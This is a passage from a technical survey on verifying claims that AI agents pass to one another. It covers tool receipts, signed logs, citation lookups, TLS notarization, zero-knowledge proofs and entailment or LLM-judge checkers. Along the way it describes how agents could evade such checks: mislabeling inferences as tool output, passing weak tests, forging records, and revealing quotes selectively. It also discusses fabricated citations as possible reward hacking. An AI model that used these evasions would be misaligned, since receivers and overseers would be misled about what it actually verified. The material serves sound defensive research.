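Proof that tests passed shows only that an executor ran a certain command and the command reported success, not that the tests were meaningful. Some test programs accept options that select no tests and still report success. Others read settings from a folder the agent may have written to. The receiver should therefore compare the command with a list of commands it accepts. Running the tests in a fresh folder would prevent some tampering, but it wouldn't help if the agent had written weak tests and saved them as part of the code.

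A dishonest signer, or anyone else who holds its key, can forge messages, grants and log records, because the same key signs all three. Outside witnesses can limit forgery in the log. A witness adds its own signature to the log's root only if the log is consistent with every earlier version that the witness saw, which makes a rewritten history detectable. Messages and grants have no such protection. The executor also needs to be reliable. If it recorded an ordinary web request under the name of a command-line tool, the request's success could count as proof that tests had passed.

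This dependence matters most when the agents belong to different companies, because the research agent's company may well run both the signer and the executor. PCM then protects the writing agent from a confused or manipulated research agent, but not from deliberate deception by that company.

### Receipts from the agent's runtime

In a simpler design, the runtime (the program that runs tools for the model) issues a receipt for each tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such system, NabaOS. Each receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, selected facts from the output and the time. The runtime adds an HMAC, a code computed from the receipt's data and a secret key that the model never sees.

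The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number. After writing its answer, it labels each claim as, for example, tool output, inference, a statement from an outside source or a report that nothing was found, and names the receipt that supports the claim. A program then looks up the receipt and compares it with the claim. The program would flag a claim if the research agent wrote "I fetched S" and cited a receipt that did not exist, or if it wrote that a search found five trials when the receipt recorded three.

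Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 errors of each of six types. The system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false statements that nothing was found, 89.1% of altered facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well with inferences presented as tool output (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%). Overall, Basu reports a detection rate of 91%, false alarms on 4% of clean answers and an added delay of 12 milliseconds.

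Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. With equal numbers of each type, the six rates average 87%, not 91%. The system also missed 5.8% of invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail. The paper states that the HMAC protects the result count, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts.

The errors were artificial, as Basu acknowledges, and natural ones may be subtler. A receipt may also fail to expose a misleading paraphrase of a tool's output. The check relies on labels that the model itself must supply. Between 85% and 92% of answers included them, depending on the model, and the system treated the rest as having no evidence. A model that always labelled its inferences as tool output could evade part of the check.

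The HMAC is a more basic problem for messages between companies, because anyone who has the key to check it can also forge it. The writing agent would have to share the key with the research agent's company or accept that company's verdict. PCM avoids this with public-key signatures, as does *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a later receipt design. In that design, a proxy outside the agent's process issues the receipts and stores them in a Merkle tree, and the software has no function for signing text that the model wrote.

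### Receipts from the service that the agent called

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that a company's own runtime is no safeguard against the company. Figuera's design, called Sello, has the service that the agent contacts write the record. Suppose a journal's server hosts S. The research agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public key. The server delivers S and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the result and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner later finds the receipt by searching for a hash of the token.

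Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the server's key, so neither could forge this receipt without the server's cooperation or a stolen key. The receipt would therefore be stronger evidence that the agent fetched S than a record signed within the agent's own company.

The published measurements cover only the receipts' processing time and size. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, with a simulated log and no network delay. Each receipt was 467 bytes long. Figuera did not test how many false claims the receipts would expose.

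A missing receipt proves little, because the agent may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts, or the log's operator may have returned only some of the matching entries. An inclusion proof shows that a returned receipt is in the log, but doesn't show that the owner has received every matching one. Figuera suggests having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, searching a full copy of the log, or publishing each receipt in several logs.

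Lack of adoption is a larger obstacle. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no reason yet for services to issue receipts, although regulation or payment systems might create one. The design also serves the agent's owner rather than other agents, so the writing agent cannot decrypt the journal's receipt and would depend on the owner to disclose it.

| | Basu | Ghosh | Figuera |
|---|---|---|---|
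| Who writes the record | The runtime that runs the agent's tools | A separate signer, with results from an executor | The service that the agent called |
| Who can check it | Holders of the secret key | Receivers that hold the signer's public key | The agent's owner |
| Whose honesty it relies on | The operator of the runtime | The operators of the signer and the executor | The service |
| Test on false claims | 1,200 scripted answers with errors | 712 lies | None |

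Within a single company, the main risk is that the model invents a result, so receipts from the runtime may be enough. If the agent's software might be compromised, the record should come from a separate signer. A receiver that distrusts the sender's company needs a record from outside that company, which is rarely available for now.

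## Whether the cited source exists and is the one the agent read

Before the writing agent can judge whether S supports the relapse figure, it has to find S and check that its copy matches the one the research agent read. Ordinary programs can do most of this, which is largely looking up records and comparing text.

### Looking up a reference

A reference to a paper usually includes the title, authors, year and journal, and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers for the document. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a workflow for university teachers who mark dissertations, starts by following the DOI or link and searching indexes such as Crossref and PubMed for the title. If the checker finds a record, they compare its authors, year, venue and page numbers with those in the reference. *RefVerifier* (2026) also downloads the paper and checks whether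 the title on its first page matches the reference, in case the download is the wrong file.

The checker has to compare several fields because an invented reference can have real parts. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) discusses an earlier analysis of 100 fabricated citations. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and 27 had some corrupted details. Another four had a "hijacked" identifier, which apparently means a real identifier that belongs to another work. The DOI in such a reference opens a real paper, so a checker that tested only the DOI would approve the reference. *Hallucination Detector* reports that the author field was the most revealing one to compare.

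A lookup can fail even when the source exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from four collections of scientific papers. Their first search missed 4.9%, often because the source was not an academic work or the program had misread the title. A language model then removed the non-academic items and corrected the titles, leaving 1.54%, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar. Some references from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also failed every lookup, so they counted only the increase since then as fabricated, without deciding which individual references were.

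The writing agent does have to decide about an individual reference. If it can't find S, the sensible verdict is "unproven", but if the DOI leads to a different work, the reference has failed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, was similarly cautious, calling a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and the reference contained demonstrably false details. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) found five automatic tools useful as an early warning, but errors in reading references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases limited the tools' accuracy.

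Many of an agent's sources are web pages without a DOI. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked these by requesting each link. If the server returned an error or did not respond, their program checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had a saved copy. They called a dead link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. They did not count a link as dead if the server refused access, because servers often block automated requests. In a check with a real browser, 99.7% of the pages that had refused access were live.

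Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them. A real page that vanished before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated.

### How often models invent references

The rates depend heavily on whether the model can search the web and whether a person reviews the result. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The other two studies in the table covered models with web search and papers that people had submitted or published.

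| Setting | What counted as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models writing biomedical references from memory | A reference that names no indexed paper | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model |
| Ten models and agents with web search | A dead link with no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3% of links |
| Papers in four collections, August 2025 | The increase in untraceable titles since ChatGPT's release | 0.21% to 1.91% of references |

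Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In the biomedical study, 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 were fabricated, and only 31.8% were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, partly because it answered only about half of the prompts. For comparison, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The prompts and subjects differed, so these figures do not establish a trend.

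Among the systems with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of invented links, and it cited 113 links per question on average. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its links, though 10.1% were dead. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the system to check. All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier.

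Although the percentages for papers are low, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 false references in 2025. Peer review removed few of them. When the researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions.

Training may contribute to fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that developers reward models for answers that look well supported, and that a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it. If training does contribute, better search alone will not eliminate fabrication.

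### References that are partly wrong

When models can search, they make small errors far more often than they invent details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with web search on 931 papers. The models were given each paper's title and first author and asked for the full reference. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. Most of the errors were omissions. The models invented 1.8% of the fields and took another 1.0% from a different paper or the wrong version. They got 92.7% of the fields right for frequently cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, so they seem to have relied partly on memory even while searching.

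Some errors affected only one field, such as the page numbers. In others, the model had described another paper, so the authors, title and venue were all wrong. The writing agent can still find S if the research agent gives the wrong page numbers. But if the research agent gives the authors, journal and DOI of an earlier trial of Drug D, the writing agent will open the wrong report and compare the 30% figure with the wrong data.

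A program can prevent most of these errors by copying the reference from a database instead of letting the model write it. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's record by its identifier. When the models used these records to revise their references in a separate step, the share of references without errors rose to 78.3%.

Rao and colleagues similarly gave models a tool to test links before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%, but the improvement is large either way. The tool couldn't determine the status of another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and servers that block automated visitors.

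Repairing a dead link can falsify a claim's provenance. An agent may search for a live page that seems to support the same statement and cite that instead, even though the claim did not come from that page. To avoid this, the surrounding program could let the agent cite only addresses in its log of fetched pages.

### Recording the version that the agent read

Even a correct reference may lead to different text a week later. Website owners edit pages, and journals correct and retract papers. The research agent's software can guard against this by saving a snapshot of S when it fetches it. A useful record would contain:

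- the address and the time of retrieval
- the file as it arrived, with its hash
- the text that a program extracted from the file for the model to read, with its own hash
- the exact passage on which the claim relies, and its position in the text

Both the file and the extracted text are worth saving, because extraction can introduce errors. If it dropped the table row with the results for all patients, the 10% figure never reached the model, and someone checking only the file would not discover the omission.

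Suppose the research agent includes the file's hash in its message, and the writing agent downloads S and computes the same hash. The match shows that the writing agent's file is identical to the one the research agent's software hashed. It does not show that the model read the file, since the software could have hashed S without showing it to the model. It also does not show when the research agent obtained the file, unless someone else recorded the time. The match does not help check the relapse figure either, because S contains both the 30% and the 10% result and its hash is the same whichever one the agent reports.

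The hashes may differ because of a trivial change, such as a new advertisement on a web page or a download date that the publisher stamps on a PDF. The writing agent can therefore look for the recorded passage in the current text. If the passage is missing, it can ask the research agent for the snapshot and check it against the hash in the original message. A match would prove that the research agent has not altered the snapshot since sending the message, but not that the journal ever published it, because an agent could also hash a fake trial report it had written.

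### Having a third party witness the retrieval

If S is public and has not changed, the writing agent can download it. A witness is useful if S has changed, has disappeared or is behind a login.

The research agent can't prove what it read by recording its connection to the journal's server. As with mutual TLS, the agent holds the same keys as the server, so it could have forged the recording. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

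**A logging gateway** is a server that fetches pages for agents. The research agent sends it the address of S. The gateway connects to the journal, checks the journal's certificate and downloads the report. It then saves the text, signs a record of the address, time and hash, and passes the text to the agent. This resembles the executor in Ghosh's design, which writes attested records of tool calls. A gateway should add little delay, but its operator can read everything that passes through, including passwords, and could forge a record, so the writing agent has to trust the operator.

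**TLSNotary** is an open-source project that avoids showing the text to the witness, which it calls a notary. It relies on multi-party computation, a technique that lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. For S, it would work as follows:

1. The research agent's software and the notary jointly open a TLS connection to the journal's server. Each holds only a share of the keys, so neither can forge a response alone.
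2. They work together to encrypt the request and decrypt the response. The notary never sees the text.
3. The software produces commitments to the request and response. A commitment fixes data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
4. The notary signs a statement that the connection was genuine, together with the commitments.
5. The research agent reveals S, or part of it, to the writing agent, which checks the notary's signature and whether the text matches the commitment. The agent can keep its login details hidden.

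The notary and the research agent could still collude to invent a connection. The writing agent's company can rule this out by acting as the notary, but it must then be online during the retrieval. Otherwise, the writing agent could require statements from several independent notaries.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster mode in which the notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy that it cannot read. Afterward, the research agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows another party that the recorded traffic fits a genuine TLS session without revealing the secret data behind it. This mode also relies on nobody being able to redirect the connection between the notary and the journal to a fake server. The journal might block the request because it comes from the notary's address, which may belong to a data center.

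The project's own measurements, in TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), give these times for a request of 1 kilobyte and a response of 2 kilobytes:

| Connection | Joint computation | Forwarding through the notary |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fiber | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

Joint computation is slow mainly because the agent must first upload about 30 megabytes of data. Longer responses add little time if the agent reveals the whole response. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the times on a cable connection stayed at about 14.5 and 1.6 seconds for responses of up to 51 kilobytes. Hiding even one byte of a 51-kilobyte response added about three seconds. A full trial report with figures can be much larger than the responses tested.

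These delays seem acceptable for an important claim but not for every page that an agent opens. They have already driven away one user, the payment service Peer. TLSNotary reports that Peer switched to trusted hardware and cut its checks from about thirty seconds to under one second. Peer's new approach requires trusting the chip and the company that vouches for it. Another obstacle is support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, which the roadmap of PSE, the group behind TLSNotary, listed as paused in May 2026.

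*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a related design in which the agent and a verifier also share the keys. The agent must commit to the server's response before it learns the verifier's share, so it can't forge the response afterward. Over a wide-area network, setting up the connection took 2.85 seconds and the request took 2.52 seconds. Proving statements about the data took another 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the application.

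Zhang and colleagues also considered an agent that reveals part of a genuine response to give a false impression. The research agent could reveal "relapse fell by 30%" from S and hide "among patients who completed treatment". DECO can prevent this for structured data by proving which field an extract came from. A sentence in a trial report has no such fields, so the writing agent should ask for the whole page or section.

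DECO's security analysis assumes an honest server. A notarized session establishes what the journal's server sent. If an attacker had replaced S on the server, the notary would have attested to the replacement.

### Proving something about data without showing it

Sometimes an agent must not reveal its source. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, considers a trading agent that must show another agent that a client's order is within a $10 million limit, without disclosing the amount. Usually, the agent would either send the amount or write "I checked, and it is within the limit", a claim the other agent can't verify.

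In Gopalakrishna's system, the trading agent's software commits to the amount v by computing

C = vG + rH,

where r is a random secret number, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. The receiver learns C but cannot work out v from it. It can subtract C from a commitment to the limit, which gives a commitment to the limit minus v. The software then proves that both v and the limit minus v are between 0 and 2³² − 1. This is possible only if v is within the limit.

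Gopalakrishna's example uses an order of $7.35 million, or 735 million cents. The limit is 1,000 million cents, so the difference is 265 million and both numbers are in range. For an order of $12.5 million, the difference would be −250 million, and no valid proof would exist.

On one processor core, a proof for 32-bit numbers took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. The paper gives these figures for the whole limit check, but its results table lists them for proving a single range. The limit check needs two ranges, so its figures are probably somewhat higher. The system rejected altered proofs and proofs reused for another order. It also rejected rules that the company's policy team had not signed, so a compromised agent could not simply raise the limit.

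But the proof concerns the amount the software committed to, which may differ from the amount in the order. If the order is for $12.5 million and the software commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a greater limitation than the resources the proofs require.

One remedy is to create the proof next to the database that holds the order and have the database sign the commitment. Another is to run the proving software in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed statement identifying the program inside it. Gopalakrishna's design links this statement to the proof so that neither is valid if the other is replaced. The tests used a mock authority to sign the statements, so they show that the procedure works but not that it is secure on real hardware. The signed statement also identifies only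 the program, not the data fed into it, so the program would have to open its own secure connection to the database from inside the enclave.

Even if this gap were closed, a proof could still rest on data that does not fit the claim. Suppose the results of the Drug D trial were confidential, and the research agent offered a proof that "relapse among treated patients was at most 15%". The agent could produce a valid proof from the 14% figure in the correct database. But that figure covers only patients who completed treatment, and the rate among all treated patients was 18%.

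### Content signed by its publisher

A journal could make a witness unnecessary by signing S itself. The C2PA and Verifiable Credentials standards offer ways to sign content so that anyone can check it later, wherever the copy came from.

C2PA attaches a signed label to a file. The label contains a hash of the file's content and information about its origin. If the journal had labeled S, the writing agent could check a copy from the research agent without contacting the journal. A Verifiable Credential contains a signed statement, usually in machine-readable fields, and does not have to refer to a file. For example, a trial registry could issue one stating that the trial of Drug D had enrolled 400 patients.

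| | C2PA label on S | Verifiable Credential about the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Likely signer | The journal | The trial registry |
| What the signature protects | The file and the information about its origin | The registry's statement |
| What a valid signature leaves open | Whether the trial's results are right | Whether the trial really had 400 patients |

As noted earlier, both specifications acknowledge that a valid signature does not make the signed content true.

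The writing agent can use a credential without interpreting any prose, because "patients: 400" is already a separate claim with a known issuer. With a labeled copy of S, it still has to read the report. Neither standard helps if the journal or registry does not sign. Zhang and colleagues object similarly to every scheme that needs the website's cooperation, because adoption is expensive and the website decides what its users can prove.

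## Whether the source supports the claim

Once the writing agent has the right version of S, it must decide whether S supports "Drug D cut relapse by 30%". For this it needs a definition of support and a method efficient enough to apply to every claim.

### A test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets it if an ordinary reader, with a chosen level of confidence, would agree with this sentence:

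> According to P, s.

Here s is the statement and P is the cited part or parts of the source. The statement must first make sense on its own, so an extractor replaces words such as "I" and "today".

In the example, the sentence to check is "According to S, Drug D cut relapse by 30%." A reader who knows S should disagree with it, because S reports 30% only for patients who completed treatment, and the figure for all patients is 10%. S would support the claim if "among patients who completed treatment" were added.

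The source does not have to contain the claim's exact words or numbers. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The text supports the statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who can add and knows that these films make up the trilogy. Similarly, S would support the 30% figure for completers even if it gave only the rates of 20% and 14%.

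The standard does not cover whether the source is accurate or well chosen. Rashkin and colleagues leave those questions to separate measures. It also relies on a reader's judgement, and a hurried reader who sees "30%" in S might accept the unrestricted claim. An automatic checker can make the same mistake.

### Matching quotations

The simplest automatic check requires the sender to quote the passage behind each claim. A program then searches the source for those exact words, usually ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. If it finds them, the sender did not invent the quotation.

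In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues described GopherCite, an early system built around quotations. According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a second model scored whether each quoted passage supported the claim, and GopherCite's developers used these scores as the reward in training.

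The second step is necessary because a real quotation can mislead, just as a partly revealed web page can. Requiring the research agent to quote whole sentences would stop it from cutting off "among patients who completed treatment", but wouldn't help if that restriction were in the previous sentence.

Counting the words a claim shares with its source doesn't show whether the source supports it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that scientific claims shared about as many words with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them.

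### Entailment models and their thresholds

An entailment model is usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labeled. It takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely the passage is to entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. S's sentence about completers neither entails nor contradicts the unrestricted relapse claim. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.65, and the checker accepts claims whose entailment score is at least that high. Lowering the threshold lets through more supported claims but also more unsupported ones.

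Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages from the SciFact dataset. The checkers included DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model; AttrScore-3B, a model trained specifically to check citations; and GPT-4o, instructed to act as a judge.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
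| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Much of this variation comes from how high a score each checker requires to count a claim as supported. Goo and colleagues also compared AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa by how often each gave a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one. All three did so between 87% and 90% of the time.

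The choice of checker therefore strongly affects how reliable an agent appears. When Goo and colleagues applied the five checkers to the same AI-written answers, the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged were accepted by another. A developer who reports that 3% of an agent's citations lack support should name the checker and its threshold.

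Goo and colleagues choose a threshold based on the share of unsupported claims that the checker must catch. They collect claims known to be unsupported and sort them by score. With 99 such claims and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the checker flags every claim that scores no higher. A new unsupported claim then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that it comes from the same population as the 99.

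That condition is easy to violate. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of unsupported claims, using claims paired with other passages from the same research paper. Most of these pairs were easy to reject. The threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is about the right subject but does not support the claim. The Drug D claim is of this harder kind. Resetting the threshold with similar examples restored the guarantee but flagged more supported claims.

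### Language-model judges

A general language model can also act as the judge. The program gives it the claim, the source text and instructions, and the model returns a verdict with a reason. Leung and colleagues asked their judges whether the facts, numbers and dates in a claim appeared in the cited page and whether anything contradicted them. The verdict was either "supported" or "not supported", and missing information counted as "not supported".

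Researchers tested eight models on 624 claims with links, taken from one long report on 25 topics ranging from Amtrak to black holes. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every label. The cited page supported only 115 of the claims (18.4%).

The judges' F1 scores for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

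Models with similar F1 scores can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.4-mini, with an F1 of 0.67, rejected 21 of the 115 supported claims and accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B, with 0.65, rejected 54 and accepted only about 12. (These counts follow from the reported rates.) GPT-OSS-120B would be the better choice for a receiver when accepting unsupported claims does more harm, and GPT-5.4-mini when rejecting supported ones does.

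### Numbers, negation, scope and scattered evidence

Leung and colleagues found that the judges rejected some types of altered claim more often than others. The rate was nearly 100% for claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but about 86% for understated numbers, for facts credited to the wrong person, and for mixtures of true and false statements. These rates may overstate how well the judges detected alterations. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, yet only 18.4% had support, so many of the pages evidently lacked even the original facts. A judge could reject an altered claim for that reason without noticing the alteration.

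A program can reject any claim that contains a number missing from the source. This catches invented figures but also rejects correct calculations, such as the 558 minutes for the film trilogy. It would not catch the Drug D error, because "30%" appears in its source.

**Negation.** Judges handle plain reversals well, but claims about absence are difficult. For example, a source that doesn't mention side effects does not support the claim that no patient had a serious side effect. *GANDR* (2026), which audits the citations in AI-written legal answers, describes claims about absence as a known problem because there may be no passage to cite.

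A claim can contain the right number and still apply it to too many patients, too long a period or too many countries. Leung and colleagues included this error, which they call overgeneralization, but did not report a separate rate for it. A judge might do better if the program asked it both which patients the 30% describes in S and which patients it describes in the claim, though this is untested.

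**Evidence in several places.** The earlier inference that the drug prevents 20 relapses per 1,000 patients needs the relapse rates with and without the drug, which may be on different pages of S. A checker that reads one short extract at a time can find support anywhere in the document but may not combine two extracts. Cutting off the text is worse, and Goo and colleagues report that checking only the beginning of each passage made the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

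### Checking the right source

A checker that pools everything the agent retrieved will miss a claim credited to the wrong source. If the research agent had also read a press release that gave the 30% figure without qualification, the checker would pass "According to S, Drug D cut relapse by 30%."

ProvenanceGuard, the system that Alvarez and colleagues built for medical agents, avoids this by keeping the output of each tool separate and labelled. After splitting an answer into claims, it processes each one in four steps:

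1. **Find the likeliest source.** The program converts the claim and each source into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It selects the source whose average embedding is closest to that of the claim.
2. **Test the claim against that source alone.** An entailment model compares the claim with the relevant part of the source. Further checks look for numbers, dates and identifiers that the source lacks, and for words in the claim that match nothing in the passage.
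3. **Combine the results.** A random forest, a model that averages the results of 400 decision trees, turns these signals into a probability of support. The claim passes this step if the probability is at least 0.65, a threshold that the researchers chose on a separate set of claims.
4. **Compare the source with the one named.** If the answer credits a different kind of source, the program flags the claim even though it has support.

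In one example, an answer credits a patient's asthma diagnosis to PubMed, a database of medical literature. The program finds the diagnosis in the patient's record and flags the attribution. If an answer doesn't name a source, the program assumes that facts about a patient should come from patient records and general medical facts from the literature.

The program looks for the best match first instead of going straight to the named source, so it can report which source supports a misattributed claim. But its last step compares kinds of source, so it might treat S and the press release as the same kind and miss the misattribution. When a message names its source as precisely as "source S", the receiver can avoid this problem by testing the claim against S directly.

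Alvarez and colleagues used 281 recorded runs of a medical agent, with synthetic or de-identified patient data. Language models labelled 2,325 claims from 266 of these runs, and human experts reviewed the labels of the 361 claims in the final test. The table compares ProvenanceGuard with four checkers that combine the evidence. F1 here measures how well each system identified the claims it should block.

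| Checker | F1 for blocking | Identifies the source |
|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 0.802 | Yes |
| MiniCheck | 0.783 | No |
| RAGAS | 0.758 | No |
| AlignScore | 0.662 | No |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.436 | No |

The lead over MiniCheck was not statistically significant. Keeping sources apart lets the checker identify the source, but it therefore does not make the checker much better at finding unsupported claims. Combining the signals mattered more for accuracy. An initial version that used the entailment model's labels directly judged 36% of claims correctly, compared with 81% for the final system.

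ProvenanceGuard was 85.8% accurate in choosing the right source, but each claim had at most two candidate sources, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. On the harder set of 263 claims with many similar sources, it chose correctly for 50.3%. It got both the source and the source's relation to the claim right for 22.9% of the harder set, and for only 12.7% of the claims whose candidates included a record on the same topic from the wrong chart or patient.

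The random test set contained no claims that were supported but credited to the wrong kind of source. Alvarez and colleagues therefore created 50, and ProvenanceGuard detected them all. Each contained a single explicit swap, so the result confirms that the mechanism works in simple cases but doesn't measure how well it would handle subtler ones. How often agents make this error in practice is also unknown.

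ProvenanceGuard blocks an entire answer if any claim fails. It blocked 173 of the 281 full answers, and a repair program then revised them until they passed. But in 144 cases, the program did this by replacing what remained unverified with a cautious reply that made no factual claim.

### How many flags are right

The value of a flag depends on how many claims were unsupported to begin with. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are unsupported. A checker catches 85 of these, and it also wrongly flags 72 of the 900 supported claims. Then

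share of flags that are right = 85 ÷ (85 + 72) = 54%,

share of passed claims that are unsupported = 15 ÷ (15 + 828) = 1.8%.

The checker has reduced the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 1.8%, but almost half of its flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 79 others, so about one flag in ten would be right.

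The next table applies error rates measured by Goo and colleagues, Leung and colleagues and Alvarez and colleagues to the same 1,000 claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (of 100) | Supported claims flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 85 | 72 | 54% | 1.8% |
| AttrScore-3B | 54 | 90 | 38% | 5.4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97 | 675 | 13% | 1.3% |
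| GPT-5.4-mini | 86 | 165 | 34% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 423 | 19% | 0.5% |
| ProvenanceGuard | 99 | 272 | 27% | 0.1% |

The rates come from three different datasets, so the table isn't a ranking of the checkers. But all five wrongly flagged a larger share of supported claims than the illustrative checker did. Only AttrScore came close, and it missed almost half of the unsupported claims. The checkers might do better on easier claims.

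The real share of unsupported claims also varies with how an agent works. Leung and colleagues cite an earlier test of 14 models in which the accuracy of cited facts fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. A receiver should label a sample of its own agents' claims as supported or unsupported before deciding how much to trust a flag.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims in a message. If a message contains ten supported claims and the checker wrongly flags 8% of such claims independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Rejecting a whole message for one flagged claim would therefore block most long messages. Holding back only the flagged claims, or sending them for review, is more practical.

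### Whether language models should check language models

A language model used to check another model's claim may misread the source, fill gaps from its own memory, or be swayed by confident wording, just as the first model might. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers.

The judge has an easier task than the research agent, which had to find sources, choose among them and summarize what they reported. The judge only has to decide whether one passage supports one claim.

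*GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models with web search whether 100 references were valid, half of which were not. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56%, but only by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references. In *FACTUM* (2026), by contrast, a Llama model answered narrow questions about whether a source attested to a statement. Its agreement with people was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was almost as high as the 0.71 agreement between two people.

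Checking whether a reference exists takes a database lookup, and a model that does this poorly may still be good at judging whether a source supports a claim. Narrowing the question doesn't always make it easy, though. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that judging support in legal writing remains difficult even when the cited authority is already known. In *GANDR*, a model and two law-trained annotators chose among four verdicts for each claim, and the model matched the annotators on only 45.8% of claims, with a kappa of 0.275. They often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with it, so a simpler choice between "supported" and "not supported" would have produced more agreement.

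Results from Leung and colleagues give some support to the worry about shared mistakes. Two of their judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 93.6% of 1,248 decisions, which covered both support and relevance. The reported scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in about 196 decisions. The two judges disagreed in only about 80, so Gemini must have made the same mistake in at least 116 of the 196, or 59%. As a second judge with the same instructions, Gemini would therefore have missed most of GPT-OSS-120B's errors. Some of these shared mistakes may come from the instructions, which did not clearly separate relevance from support.

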